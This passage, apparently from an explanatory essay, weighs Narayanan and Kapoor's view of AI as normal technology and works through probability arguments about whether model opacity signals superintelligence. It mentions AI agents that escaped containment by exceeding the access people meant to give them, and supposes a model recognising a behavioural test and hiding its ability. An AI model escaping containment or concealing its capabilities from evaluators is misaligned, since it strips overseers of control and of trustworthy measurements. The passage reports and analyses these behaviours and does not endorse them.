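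Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that a sudden leap to overwhelming power is likely. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they distinguish what a system can do from its power to change the world. That power also depends on what people connect the system to and how quickly organisations adopt it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process to be gradual. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is a reason not to assume that abilities will grow smoothly, but it doesn't refute their point about power, since a model can be very good at unfamiliar games without controlling anything. The agents that escaped containment are a more serious problem for their view, because they exceeded the access people meant to give them.

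Opacity is hardly evidence of superintelligence, because ordinary models are opaque too. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a new model a 1 in 1,000 chance of being superintelligent, based on its size and training, and then learns that nobody can read its weights. If this were true of every superintelligent model and of 99% of the others, the chance would rise only from 0.100% to 0.101%.

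Suppose an inspection of the weights would detect superintelligence nine times out of ten and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would cut the chance of superintelligence to about 1 in 10,000. Opacity prevents this check, but an equally reliable behavioural test would serve just as well unless the model could recognise the test and hide its ability.
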